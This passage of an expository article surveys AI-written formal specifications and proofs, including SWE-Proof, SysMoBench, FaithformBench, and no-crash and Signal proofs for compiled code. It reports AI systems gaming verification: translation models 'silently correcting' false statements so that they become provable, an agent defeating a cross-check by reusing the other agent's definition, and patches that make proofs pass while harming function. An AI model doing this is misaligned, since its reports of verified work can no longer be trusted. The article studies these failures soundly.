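One issue concerned Matplotlib, a library for drawing plots. In histograms drawn as an outline, the axis did not stretch to fit, so part of the plot was cut off. Matplotlib had calculated the plot's boundaries from a simplified copy of the outline that left out some of its points. The specification describes the right boundaries for any list of points. If the list is empty, there are none. Otherwise they are four numbers, xmin, xmax, ymin and ymax, for which

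every point (x, y) has xmin ≤ x ≤ xmax and ymin ≤ y ≤ ymax, and

each of the four numbers is a coordinate of some point: xmin and xmax of an x, ymin and ymax of a y.

For the points (0, 0), (1, 5) and (2, 1), the box runs from 0 to 2 horizontally and from 0 to 5 vertically. If the simplified copy drops (1, 5), the old code puts the top boundary at 1 and violates the first condition. A box a thousand times too large would still contain every point and meet the first condition, so the second condition requires the box to fit tightly.

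The repaired code calls an existing Matplotlib function that can return either a simplified outline or the full one. The agents assumed as an axiom, without verifying the function, that it returns exactly the original points in order when simplification is switched off. The repaired code then goes through the points and widens the box whenever a point lies outside it. The Lean proof shows that the result meets the specification for every list of points.

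The proof applies to a Lean version of the repair that uses exact fractions, while Matplotlib runs Python and rounds its numbers. To claim that a verified repair resolves the issue, Ma and colleagues therefore explicitly assume that the axioms are true of the unchanged functions and that the verified code matches the Python repair. They tested the axioms by running the real functions on many inputs. They also compared the verified code with the Python repairs on nearly 130 million inputs across the 500 issues and found no disagreement. For Velvet and Lean, this comparison relied on an agent-written Python translation, which they consider the weakest part of their method. They used tests and language-model auditors to check that each specification matched what the developers wanted.

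### What a correct specification is worth

Given only the issue and the code, Claude Opus 4.8 produced repairs that passed the hidden tests for 425 of the 500 issues (85.0%). Auditors then looked for an input on which the agent's repair behaved differently from the developers' repair. They found one for many of the passing repairs, and the success rate fell to 58.2%, a loss of 134 repairs. That is about 31.5% of the repairs that had passed, somewhat more than the "quarter" in the paper's summary.

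Some of these 134 repairs may have been correct, since a repair can differ from the developers' version on a point that the issue left open. The audit could also have missed real faults, because it only searched for differences. The hidden tests were too weak to show whether a repair was correct.

Ma and colleagues then varied what the agent received. The ranges in the table cover the three verification tools, and the two columns come from separate runs.

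| What the agent had | Passed the hidden tests | Passed the tests and verified |
|---|---|---|
| Only the issue | 85.0% | – |
| A specification it wrote itself | 83.8–85.6% | 84.0–85.4% |
| The location of the repair | 88.2% | – |
| The location and a specification it wrote itself | – | 89.6–92.0% |
| A correct specification | 94.0–96.2% | 93.6–95.0% |

A correct specification raised the success rate from 85% to about 95%, while one that the agent wrote itself gave no gain. The agent nearly always managed to verify its code against its own specification, so writing proofs was not the obstacle. A correct specification helped partly by showing which functions needed to change, but that information alone raised the rate only to 88.2%. Agents that knew which functions to change and also wrote their own specification did slightly better still, although a difference of a few points could partly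 be chance.

Ma and colleagues also tried specifications in structured English, and with these the agent passed the hidden tests on 97.8% of issues. The formal language therefore does not explain the gain. A correct specification of either kind gives the agent information that the bug report lacks.

Ma and colleagues argue that formal specifications have a different advantage. With the English specifications, the success rate fell from 97.8% to 80.0% when auditors searched for differences from the developers' repair. With the formal ones, it fell by only 0.9 percentage points on average when the repair also had to pass formal verification. However, the auditors could object to any difference in behaviour, while the verifier checked only what the formal specification covered. For one issue in Django, a web framework, the English specification ruled out an extra database query, but none of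 the three formal ones did. Some of the verified repairs might also have failed the auditors' search.

### What the agent's specifications left out

In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote specifications from only the issue and the code. Three language models audited each specification, and about 56% passed (46.0% with Nagini, 60.0% with Velvet and 61.4% with Lean). The main failure was missing behaviour, which affected 42.5% of the specifications on average. These specifications were usually right about the functions they described, but they left out other functions that the issue also required changing. About 13% of the specifications were too strong, fewer than 4% were too weak, and fewer than 4% excluded legitimate inputs.

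Ma and colleagues call a specification "faithful" if it covers all the required behaviour and "sound" if correct code can meet it. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification "sound" if it accepts nothing wrong, so the word has different meanings in the two papers.

The quality of a specification was a useful but limited sign of whether the repair worked. When the agent wrote both the specification and the repair, 92.3% of the specifications for unresolved issues failed the audit, compared with 50.5% for resolved issues, where the repair passed the hidden tests. Difficult issues may simply lead to both bad specifications and bad repairs. Because so many specifications failed the audit even when the repair passed, a user would have learned little from an agent's report that it had verified its own repair.

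The same model family did far better when it could see the answer, as the agents that built the benchmark could. They produced an acceptable specification for all 500 issues. This suggests that an AI's main difficulty is working out what behaviour is required, and that it can express that behaviour formally once it knows. Larger tasks are harder. On CodeSpecBench, a separate benchmark cited by Ma and colleagues, the best model wrote acceptable specifications for only 20.2% of tasks drawn from whole repositories.

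Some code changes cannot be described by a specification that relates inputs to outputs. Ma and colleagues also applied their method to 266 larger Python issues, and on 22 of them it failed with all three tools. Sixteen of those 22 only required renaming or moving code. If the old and new code compute the same values, such a specification cannot distinguish them.

### Describing the textbook instead of the program

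A specification can also be well written but describe a different system from the one intended. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked AI models to describe eleven existing systems in TLA+, a language for modelling systems in which many things happen at once. A TLA+ specification lists the states a system can be in and the steps it can take between them. One task was to describe the part of Etcd, a widely used database, that implements Raft, a protocol for keeping identical records on several computers.

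*Can LLMs Model Real-World Systems in TLA+*, a SIGOPS article by the benchmark's developers, describes a model of Etcd written by Claude. It looked polished at first, because its syntax was correct and it ran without errors. But it was essentially the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper and had little to do with Etcd's code.

SysMoBench detects this by recording the real system as it runs and checking whether the model allows the same steps. It also checks each model against properties the system should have. In a 2026 rerun with newer AI models, the leading ones scored nearly 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on matching the real system's behaviour and 41% on the required properties.

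Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper, a system that helps groups of servers coordinate, had errors that meant a proof about the model would have established little about ZooKeeper itself. The servers elect a leader by exchanging votes. In the real code, a server's new vote replaces its old one. Claude's model kept both, as textbook models often do, so it could count two votes from a server that had changed its vote. The model also rejected any message from a later round of voting than the receiver's own. Such messages occur in ordinary elections, and the real code moves the receiver to the later round before handling them.

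These scores are for language models that received the source code and had a few chances to correct errors. SIGOPS reports that agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can explore the code themselves, are already strong at this work. The team's own agent, Specula, gets full scores on all the current tasks. Better tools can therefore largely avoid reciting the textbook, at least where recordings of the real system exist to check against. Those recordings can be incomplete. In one run, a locking operation never occurred, so there was nothing to compare it with.

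### Quietly correcting the user's mistake

An AI may also change a requirement so that it becomes provable. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *FaithformBench*, using mathematical reasoning instead of programs. They took 12,784 steps from correct solutions and made a false version of each, for example by altering a number. Eight AI systems then translated both versions into Lean. A faithful translation of a false step is also false, so if a prover could prove the translation, the system had "silently corrected" the mistake.

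One step assumed that 3ˣ = 5, where x is a real number of about 1.46. Cornish and colleagues made the step false by changing a 45 in it to 51. The translation system Kimina had correctly declared x to be a real number in the original step, but it declared x to be a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. Anything follows logically from an impossible assumption, so the false conclusion became a valid theorem.

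All four systems trained specially for translation silently corrected many errors, and those that translated correct steps best tended to do this most. Cornish and colleagues think the likely cause is training models to produce provable statements. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, silently corrected errors much less often.

In software, the equivalent of Kimina's theorem is a precondition that no input can meet, which makes every program count as correct. A tool can often check for this by searching for an input that meets the precondition. An AI that replaces a mistaken requirement with a sensible one is harder to catch. The user might welcome the change but still needs to know about it.

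### Checking against mutants

Mutation testing can expose weak specifications as well as weak tests. Ma and colleagues changed one operator at a time in each verified repair and required most of the altered versions to fail verification. In the Matplotlib repair, replacing "if y > ymax" with "if y < ymax" produces a box of the wrong height, which violates the specification. Replacing ">" with "≥" does not change the result, so that version still passes verification. Someone has to recognise that this change is harmless, which in less obvious cases requires knowing what the program is for.

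The method changes only the functions that the specification describes, so it cannot find behaviour that the specification leaves out entirely. It would therefore miss the most common failure in SWE-Proof. It also needs a correct program to start from, and none exists yet when an AI is writing new software.

### Adversarial audits and independent agents

Another approach is to have one AI look for flaws in a specification that another has written. In SWE-Proof, auditors wrote wrong programs that the specification should reject, and correct programs in a different style that it should accept. The verifier then decided each case, so an auditor's opinion counted only if it came with a working example. The published specifications for the 500 issues correctly accepted or rejected all 16,118 of these programs.

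Concrete examples are better evidence of whether a specification is correct than a model's overall judgment. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that their tests had shown to be wrong. But a verifier can't determine whether a specification covers everything the user asked for. To judge this, the auditors in SWE-Proof had to interpret the bug report, so the 56% pass rate depends on their interpretations. A person would have to check those against what the developers meant.

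*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) has one agent formalise a set of eligibility rules while another writes a program for the same rules. If the program verifies against the specification, the agents seem to have interpreted the rules the same way. The second agent can defeat this check by calling the first agent's formal definition from its program, so the researchers search for such calls and discard those cases. They also alter the rules to test whether the specification distinguishes the altered rules from the originals. Even without such calls, the program can verify because both agents misread the rules in the same way.

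### Translating existing code

An AI has less room to invent things if it derives the specification from a program step by step. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues compared two ways of using Claude Sonnet 4 to write a specification of Etcd. When Claude wrote it directly, the specification matched 7.7% of the recorded kinds of step and satisfied 69.2% of the required properties. When a tool had Claude translate the code statement by statement and then assembled the results, the specification matched 15.4% of the kinds of step and satisfied 92.3% of the properties. Both matches were poor, but the tool was an early version of Specula, which now gets full scores.

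Like the Lean copy of CPython, such a translation includes the original's bugs. That is acceptable if the aim is to replace old code with a faster version that behaves identically, or to look for states in which the old code breaks some rule. But the translation alone can't show whether the old code does what people want. Somebody has to decide which of its behaviors are intended, and the people who knew may have left. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) mainly examines whether a model that sees a faulty program specifies what the problem requires or what the program does, using 1,403 correct and incorrect contest programs.

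### Asking the user

An AI can ask questions when a request is incomplete. *Eliciting Specifications* (2026) describes an experiment on tasks from VERINA in which an agent may ask up to three or up to ten questions. These can concern details that matter for a proof, such as what should happen with an empty list. The agent then writes a clearer description in English, which a language model translates into a formal specification in Lean. Separating these stages lets the researchers see whether a bad specification comes from missing information or faulty translation.

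Some issue reports in SWE-Proof conflict with the hidden tests, so even a careful reader could not infer the required behavior from them. In one, a function in the scikit-learn library returned a list of thresholds, and the user who reported the problem suggested limiting them to at most 1. The developers instead set the first threshold to infinity, and the hidden test requires this. Ma and colleagues found between 11 and 37 such conflicts among the 500 issues, depending on the verification tool. An agent could resolve them by asking the developers, but not by asking the user who filed the report.

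Answers will not always lead to a single correct specification. Because natural language is ambiguous, *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) aims only for a faithful translation of a requirement rather than the authoritative one. A person must still read the formal text, or trust an explanation of it, to know which meaning the AI chose.

Concentrating on a few general rules can reduce that reading. *Intent Formalization* (2026) points out that a single well-chosen class invariant, a rule that every object of some type must always obey, can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions. For example, a bank could require that no account's balance ever be negative, a rule that any of its managers could check and approve. But this rule is much weaker than a full specification. A deposit function that takes a customer's money and leaves the balance unchanged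 still satisfies it.

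## A large demonstration: no-crash proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Some requirements, such as never crashing, are the same for every user, so an AI can specify them without working out what a particular user wants, which it often gets wrong. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported that Claude had proved requirements of this kind for 123 existing open-source libraries. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, which cover 239 entry points and total about 180 million lines of Rocq. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

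Claude proved a no-crash property for particular ways of calling each library on a modelled computer. This is narrower than the aim Anthropic states when introducing the project, which is that "we need ways to prove that code is free of bugs".

### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

All 123 libraries are enrolled in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. For each library, programmers have written at least one fuzz test, a short program that takes a block of bytes from the fuzzer and passes it to the library, perhaps as an image to decode or a document to parse. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the bytes that caused the crash.

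Such a test already contains most of a specification. It determines which functions run, in what order and on what data, and the expected outcome is always that nothing goes wrong. The project could therefore convert the tests into formal specifications automatically, as OpenNET reports. In simplified form, each specification is

for every input s of less than 64 MB: the program, when run on s, exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

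The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

The strength of the theorem depends on the fuzz test. Some tests only call the library and ignore the result. Others contain assertions, for example that compressing and then decompressing data gives back the original. A proof that such an assertion never fails also establishes part of the library's functional correctness.

A theorem about a running program also needs a model of the computer. The project used RISC-V, a family of processors with a fairly small set of simple instructions. The model describes the processor's memory and registers (storage cells inside the processor) and how each instruction changes them. It also describes how Linux handles the program's requests to read input, obtain memory or exit, and it limits the program to a fixed amount of memory.

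The proofs are about the compiled code, not the C source. The compiler therefore doesn't have to be trusted, because if a compiler bug introduced a crash, the proof would fail. Programmers also don't have to rewrite their libraries in a language designed for verification. Most of the experiments with AI-written proofs required code in Lean, Dafny or Verus, and hardly any widely used software is written in those languages.

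### A proof about five instructions

Proofs about machine code are laborious, although the individual steps are simple. Parsers, for example, often have to skip the spaces between two pieces of text. In C this takes a one-line loop, which a compiler might turn into five RISC-V instructions:

```
loop:  beq   a0, a1, done     if a0 = a1, go to "done"
       lbu   a2, 0(a0)        load the byte at address a0 into a2
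       bne   a2, a3, done     if that byte is not a space, go to "done"
       addi  a0, a0, 1        add 1 to a0
       j     loop             go back to "loop"
```

Register a0 holds the address of the current byte, a1 holds the address just after the end of the text, and a3 holds the code for a space. Only the second instruction can break memory safety, because it is the only one that uses memory. The invariant is

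a0 ≤ a1, and the program may read every address from a0 up to, but not including, a1.

The first instruction leaves the loop if a0 equals a1. So if the second instruction runs, a0 is less than a1, and the read is allowed under the invariant. Adding 1 to a0 then makes it at most equal to a1, so the invariant still holds. The distance between a0 and a1 shrinks on each pass, so the loop ends, which the proof must show because the theorem requires the program to exit. The argument is the same for ten bytes of text as for 60 million.

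A full proof must also show what the loop does not change. The function that called this code has its own data in other registers and in memory, along with the address the processor must return to. Unless the proof shows that the loop preserves all of this, later steps cannot use any fact established before the loop.

Memory safety needs separate attention in machine code, which has no record of where one array ends and the next begins. If a program writes one byte past the end of an array, the byte may land in a neighbouring array, and the program may continue with corrupted data. So a program can be unsafe even if the processor never stops it with an error.

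### A missing lemma or a bug

When Claude could not complete a step of a proof, it had to decide whether it was missing a lemma or the program had a bug. Suppose the loop above lacked its first instruction. Reading the byte at a0 is safe only if a0 is less than a1, and nothing in the loop would guarantee that.

The proof step could have failed for two reasons. Perhaps every function that uses the loop first puts a zero byte at the end of the text. The loop always stops there, because a zero byte is not a space, so the program is safe and Claude needs a lemma stating that the zero byte is always present. Or perhaps one function leaves out the zero byte, and a text that ends in spaces sends the loop past the end of the array. Then the program has a bug, and the failed step shows what kind of input triggers it.

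If Claude found a bug, it patched the program and proved the theorem for the patched version. Rocq's kernel then checked the finished proof.

The kernel guards against only one of the two ways Claude could misjudge a failed step. If Claude mistook a bug for a missing lemma, it would waste time trying to prove something false, but the kernel would never accept a proof. If it mistook safe code for buggy code, it would change the program unnecessarily, and the kernel would accept a proof about the changed program.

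A no-crash theorem doesn't require the program to be useful, so a patch that makes the theorem provable can still do harm. For example, a patch could make a parser safe by having it reject every input. Somebody therefore has to review each patch, or at least run the library's ordinary tests on it.

### Why 391 lines of C needed 630,000 lines of proof

cJSON is a small library for reading and writing JSON, a common text format for data. Its proof shows how large these proofs become: 391 lines of C needed about 630,000 lines of Rocq, or roughly 1,600 lines of proof for each line of code. For seL4's hand-written proof of functional correctness, the ratio was only 23.

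Much of the difference comes from working with machine code. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. At that rate, the five-instruction loop would take about 170 lines. This is plausible if the proof has to track every register and all relevant memory from one instruction to the next.

At the same rate, the cJSON proof would cover about 19,000 instructions, nearly 50 for each line of C. Compilers seldom produce that many. The extra instructions probably come mainly from the standard C library, since the compiled program contains its own copy of every library function it uses. For instance, cJSON uses the library to convert numbers to and from text. Numbers such as 0.1 have no exact binary form, so the conversion takes long calculations with many loops. Each of these loops needs an invariant, even though it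 isn't in cJSON's own code.

cJSON's proof is not unusually long for the project. The average is about 750,000 lines per entry point. Keles writes that Claude produced a billion lines of Rocq for the project, which would mean that more than four-fifths of what it wrote is not in the 180 million lines of checked proofs for the libraries. Some of the rest was presumably failed or replaced attempts.

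The proof's length makes it harder to maintain, but does not make the theorem less certain. Even if the C code stays the same, a different version of the compiler may choose other registers or move instructions to new addresses. The old proof then does not cover the new binary, and the AI has to adapt it. People could hardly do this by hand for 630,000 lines each time a library changed.

### Bugs that fuzzing had missed

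OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. These included logic errors and buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the space reserved for some data. According to Anthropic, some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

One was a fault in a decompressor that only an unusual input of about 20 MB could trigger. Fuzzers tend to miss such bugs because they usually work with short inputs, which run quickly and allow more attempts, and random changes to a short file are very unlikely to produce the right 20 MB one. In a proof, the length of the input is an unknown. If the program is safe only for inputs below some length, a step of the proof fails, and Claude can work backwards from the failure to an input that causes the fault.

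Another bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML documents. The overflow is now listed as CVE-2026-56132 in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. XML often comes from strangers over the internet, so an attacker may be able to trigger the overflow with a malicious document.

These bug findings are useful even to someone who distrusts the RISC-V model or the proofs, because anyone can confirm a bug by running the program on the input that triggers it.

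### What the theorems leave out

A no-crash proof for an entry point covers only the code that the entry point can reach. The fuzz test in cJSON's own repository uses the first four bytes of its input as settings and exits immediately unless the input's last byte is zero. Otherwise it parses the text as JSON, prints the result and deletes it. It never calls the functions that programs use to build or edit JSON data. In 2023, one of these functions, which inserts an item into a list, was found to crash on certain arguments. A no-crash theorem based on this test would have been true despite this bug.

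The requirement that the last byte be zero is also a precondition, so the theorem doesn't apply if another program passes cJSON text that doesn't end in a zero byte. That program is misusing the library, but programs do misuse libraries, and the resulting crash looks the same to the user.

Where Claude fixed a bug, the theorem is about the patched code, and older releases still have the bug. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with previously unreleased parts of the trusted base, and has invited others to check them. Anthropic is also publishing specifications that Claude could not prove. The 123 libraries are only the successes, so their number alone does not show how often an attempt succeeds. For comparison, OSS-Fuzz covers more than a thousand projects.

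The 64 MB limit excludes some well-known kinds of bug. Suppose a program reads numbers from its input into an array and then runs the faulty binary search from Java's library. With at most 64 MB of input, the array has at most about 67 million positions, so the sum of two positions is below 135 million, far too small to overflow a 32-bit integer. Claude could therefore prove that the program never crashes. But the limit applies only to the length of the input, not to the numbers in it, so the theorem still covers a tiny file that declares an enormous size for its contents.

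The model also simplifies the computer. It assumes that a program is single-threaded, meaning it does only one thing at a time. When several threads share memory, one may free a piece of it just before another uses it, and these proofs would not detect that. The model also assumes a static program, with all its library code in one file. Most Linux programs instead use dynamic linking, which means they load library code from separate files when they start. OpenNET lists threads, dynamic linking and abnormal behaviour by real hardware among the risks that the proofs do not cover.

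A theorem about one compiled version of a library doesn't automatically apply to another, partly because C leaves some operations undefined and compilers may treat these differently. For example, a programmer might try to detect overflow in a signed integer x by checking whether x + 100 is less than x. Because signed overflow is undefined, a compiler may assume that it never happens and delete the check. One compiler could keep the check and produce a safe program for RISC-V while another deletes it and produces an unsafe program for a PC, so a correct proof about the RISC-V program would not show that the PC program is safe.

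Even without all these restrictions, the theorems would not establish functional correctness. A JSON parser that reads every number as 0 can satisfy a no-crash property. A no-crash proof removes a large share of the risk for a library whose main danger is malformed files from attackers. It removes much less of the risk for an accounting program, where a wrong total can do more harm than a crash.

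### Functional correctness for the Linux kernel's zlib

The project also proved a stronger theorem about the Linux kernel's own version of zlib, the compression library that a different AI project rewrote in Lean. Claude proved that the kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, the published description of the zlib format.

The difference between this and a no-crash proof is easiest to see in decompression. The format stores repeated text as instructions to copy earlier output. The text "abcabcabc", for example, can become the letters a, b and c, followed by an instruction to go back three characters and copy six. The copying starts with the first a and continues into characters that it has only just written. If n is the length of the output so far, d is the distance to go back and m is the number of characters to copy, the rule is

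for every i from 0 to m − 1: output[n + i] = output[n + i − d].

For memory safety, it is enough that d is at least 1 and at most n, and that the output has room for m more characters. The first condition ensures that the program never reads from before the start of the output. A faulty decompressor that went back two characters instead of three would pass both checks and never crash, but it would produce "abcbcbcbc", which violates the rule above.

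The details of this copying are in a companion document, RFC 1951, and RFC 1950 adds a header and a checksum. The header is two bytes that, read as a single number, must be a multiple of 31. Many zlib files start with the bytes 120 and 156, which make 120 × 256 + 156 = 30,876, or 31 × 996. A decompressor must report an error if the header or the checksum is wrong, but a no-crash property does not require it to.

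Conformance to a published format is also a different guarantee from the theorem about the Lean version of zlib, that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. A pair of programs can satisfy that theorem by leaving the data unchanged, or by using a private format that no other software can read. A program that conforms to RFC 1950 can exchange files with every other program that does.

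zlib was a favourable case. Its format is short, stable and public, and thousands of programs already depend on everyone interpreting it in the same way. But RFC 1950 is written in English, so the formal version of it belongs to the trusted base, and a mistake in translating it could go unnoticed.

### From RISC-V to ordinary computers

Few desktop computers or servers use RISC-V; most have x86 processors, from Intel and AMD, or ARM processors. As Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Anthropic acknowledges that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM". Anthropic's proofs also concern programs that contain musl, a compact version of the standard C library, while most Linux systems use the larger and more complicated glibc.

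Claude has written a formal model of x86, which is a first step towards similar proofs for ordinary computers. x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V because an instruction can be from 1 to 15 bytes long, and many arithmetic instructions also set flags that affect later ones. If Claude's model got the effect of one instruction wrong, Rocq could accept a proof of a claim that is false for the real chip. The usual protection is to run the same instructions on the model and on a real processor and compare the results, which again relies on testing.

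The security company Zellic published a Lean proof about a complete x86 program on October 30, 2026, eight days after Anthropic's report. The proof covers the program, which contains glibc, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. Zellic and its partner V12 began the project in mid-September, combining AI models with guidance from human experts. Leip believes the proof is the first published machine-checked proof of this kind.

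Much of the difficulty comes from glibc. Before a C program reaches "main", the function where the programmer's own code begins, the C library prepares memory and other resources. On x86, glibc typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions during this stage as musl does on RISC-V. It also selects between several versions of common functions depending on the processor. For example, strcmp, which compares two pieces of text, has 14 instructions in musl on RISC-V, four of which are jumps. The version that glibc selected on Zellic's computer has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps and special instructions that process many bytes at once. Zellic had to reason about this version because glibc calls strcmp during startup.

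The theorem states that every run that reaches "main" ends in a specified way. It allows a run to crash or get stuck before "main", but restricts what the program can do in that case, such as what it may print. In this respect it is weaker than Anthropic's theorems, which require a normal exit.

Zellic's assumptions are also more specific. The processor must match the one in the company's development machine, because on another processor glibc might choose a version of strcmp that the proof doesn't cover. Linux must always grant the program's requests for memory, and nothing outside the program may interfere with it. As in Anthropic's model, the program must be single-threaded and static. It must also always load at the same address, although most Linux systems load programs at random addresses to make attacks harder.

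Zellic's proof therefore removes two of the obstacles, x86 and glibc, but not dynamic linking or ARM. The company has so far released proofs of some statements about particular programs, while Anthropic's proofs cover 239 entry points. Zellic's larger aim is to build a set of lemmas about x86 and glibc that proofs about other programs can use.

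## A second demonstration: security proofs for Signal's machine code

A messaging program could send every message unencrypted and never crash, so no-crash proofs leave out what users of a secure messenger care about most, that nobody else can read or forge their messages. On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs of such security properties for compiled code from libsignal, the library that handles encryption in the messaging app Signal. AI agents wrote the proofs using a system called AlphaProof Code. Chaudhuri and colleagues, who built the system, say these are the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

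Most earlier proofs about protocols like Signal's covered only the design. A sound design does not protect anyone if the code skips a check or keeps a key it should have deleted. As recently as June, Lean described Signal Shot, a public project to verify Signal, as a "moonshot".

### Four guarantees

The proofs concern four guarantees about a conversation between two people, whom cryptographers traditionally call Alice and Bob:

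- Handshake secrecy: nobody else can learn the first key that their devices agree on.
- Authentication: if Bob's device accepts a message as Alice's, it came from Alice's device.
- Forward secrecy: a thief who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages.
- Post-compromise security: after such a theft, the conversation can become secret again.

The devices must agree on the first key even though an attacker may see everything they send. The standard solution is a method that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976. In a toy version, everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. Alice picks the secret number 3 and sends 10, the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23. Bob picks the secret number 7 and sends 17, the remainder when 5⁷ is divided by 23. Alice then raises 17 to the power 3, Bob raises 10 to the power 7, and each divides the result by 23. Both get the remainder 14, which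 is also the remainder for 5²¹, because (5⁷)³ and (5³)⁷ both equal 5²¹. An eavesdropper sees only 10 and 17 being sent. With numbers this small, the eavesdropper could find the secrets by trial and error, but with large enough numbers no ordinary computer could find them by any known method.

An attacker might record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a large quantum computer exists. Signal's handshake, PQXDH, therefore adds another secret, exchanged by a method meant to resist quantum computers, and derives the first key from both.

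After the handshake, the devices keep changing keys. Suppose F and G are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The program encrypts message number i with the key G(kᵢ), computes

kᵢ₊₁ = F(kᵢ),

and deletes kᵢ. A thief who copies k₅ can compute k₆ and every key after it, but would have to reverse F to get k₄. This protects old messages but not new ones. To shut the thief out, the devices regularly exchange fresh Diffie–Hellman values and mix the resulting secret into the next key. The thief doesn't know the new secret, so the stolen key soon becomes useless, unless the thief uses it in time to interfere with the exchange. Signal's Double Ratchet combines these two mechanisms. The newer Triple Ratchet also mixes in secrets that are meant to resist quantum computers.

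### Perfect cryptography and real computation

Secrecy is harder to specify than sorting because it depends on everything an attacker might do, as well as on the program's output. Cryptographers have two main ways of modelling an attacker, and AlphaProof Code produced proofs using both.

A symbolic proof assumes that the cryptography is perfect. Messages are expressions, and the attacker can derive new ones only by a fixed list of rules. One rule might let anyone who has an encrypted message and its key read the message, and another might let anyone who has x compute F(x) and G(x). No rule leads from F(x) back to x. Suppose the attacker has stolen k₅ and recorded a message encrypted with G(k₄). The attacker can derive k₆, k₇, G(k₅), G(k₆) and so on, but never G(k₄), so the message stays secret. A proof about a real protocol must also allow for many conversations at once and an attacker who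 intercepts, alters and replays messages, but it still works by establishing an invariant, that no step ever gives the attacker the secret.

This approach can miss attacks because real attackers aren't limited to the list. Suppose a program encrypts numbers by adding a secret number r, and mistakenly uses the same r for two messages. An attacker who sees m₁ + r and m₂ + r can subtract one from the other and learn m₁ − m₂. A symbolic model without a rule for subtraction would miss this attack.

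A computational proof treats messages as strings of bits and allows the attacker to run any program that finishes in a feasible time. The usual definition of secrecy is a game. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, the system encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker guesses which. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, and the encryption is secure if no feasible attacker can do noticeably better. To prove this, one shows how to turn any successful attacker into a method for breaking one of the protocol's cryptographic primitives, the basic functions such as Diffie–Hellman from which it is built. The result typically has the form

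|P(the attacker guesses right) − ½| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ,

where each ε limits how well an attacker can do against one use of a primitive. With 1,000 uses and each ε at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the attacker's advantage over blind guessing is below 2⁻⁹⁰. But nobody has proved that the ε's are this small for the primitives in common use. Cryptographers believe it because years of attempts to break them have failed.

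EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports computational proofs of message confidentiality and authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security for PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet together, and a symbolic proof that the handshake stays secret from a future quantum attacker. The computational proofs apply only to attackers with ordinary computers. A symbolic model can represent a quantum computer by adding one rule that lets the attacker recover Diffie–Hellman secrets from the public values, but it still treats the quantum-resistant part as unbreakable. The proofs therefore fall well short of full post-quantum security, as Antipov (2026) notes in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*.

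### From security goals to accepted proofs

AlphaProof Code has four parts: an agent that writes specifications with human guidance, a formal model of the processor, a team of prover agents, and a gatekeeper.

People decided what Signal should guarantee, and AI models helped translate these goals into Lean. According to Antipov, the models included Gemini 4 Carbon and a competitor's model, Claude Opus 5.5. Human experts reviewed every specification. The agents in SWE-Proof worked from bug reports and often left out required behaviour. The Signal team had a better starting point, because cryptographers had spent decades working out exact definitions of properties like forward secrecy. The team could also build on earlier verification of Signal done without AI, as VPNLab reports in *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026).

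The processor model describes AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design found in almost all current smartphones. Anthropic's proofs for open-source libraries used RISC-V, and Zellic's used x86. In such a model, an instruction that adds registers x1 and x2 and puts the result in x0 has the effect

x0 := (x1 + x2) mod 2⁶⁴.

The "mod 2⁶⁴" is the wrapping round that Bentley's proof of binary search had not taken into account.

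The team compiled libsignal version 0.105.4, along with a companion library for the post-quantum ratchet, using the standard Rust compiler. As in Anthropic's project, the proofs are about the resulting machine code, which is particularly useful in cryptography. If a program overwrites an old key with zeros and never reads that memory again, a compiler may remove the overwriting as pointless and leave the key for a thief to find. A proof about the machine code can catch this change, which a proof about the source code would miss, provided the specification covers what a thief could read from memory.

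The prover agents, which ran on Gemini Carbon, worked without human guidance. They had to connect the mathematical description of the protocol to the machine code. A single step in the description, such as replacing an old key with a new one, may take hundreds of instructions that copy bytes, reserve memory and handle errors.

The gatekeeper accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification, so a bad prover could waste computing time but not change what the theorems meant.

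### What people had to read

In their technical report, Chaudhuri and colleagues count about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. The summary at the top of the company's blog post, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million". The body of the post gives "over six million", in a passage that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*. The lower figure may date from an earlier stage of the work or count only some of the files. The technical report's figure is preferable because it agrees with the body of the post.

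The proofs cover about 560 kilobytes of code. Each AArch64 instruction takes four bytes, so this is about 140,000 instructions, with about 46 lines of proof per instruction. One of Anthropic's no-crash proofs took about 33 lines per instruction, for a much weaker property. The two figures are only roughly comparable because one project used Lean and the other used Rocq.

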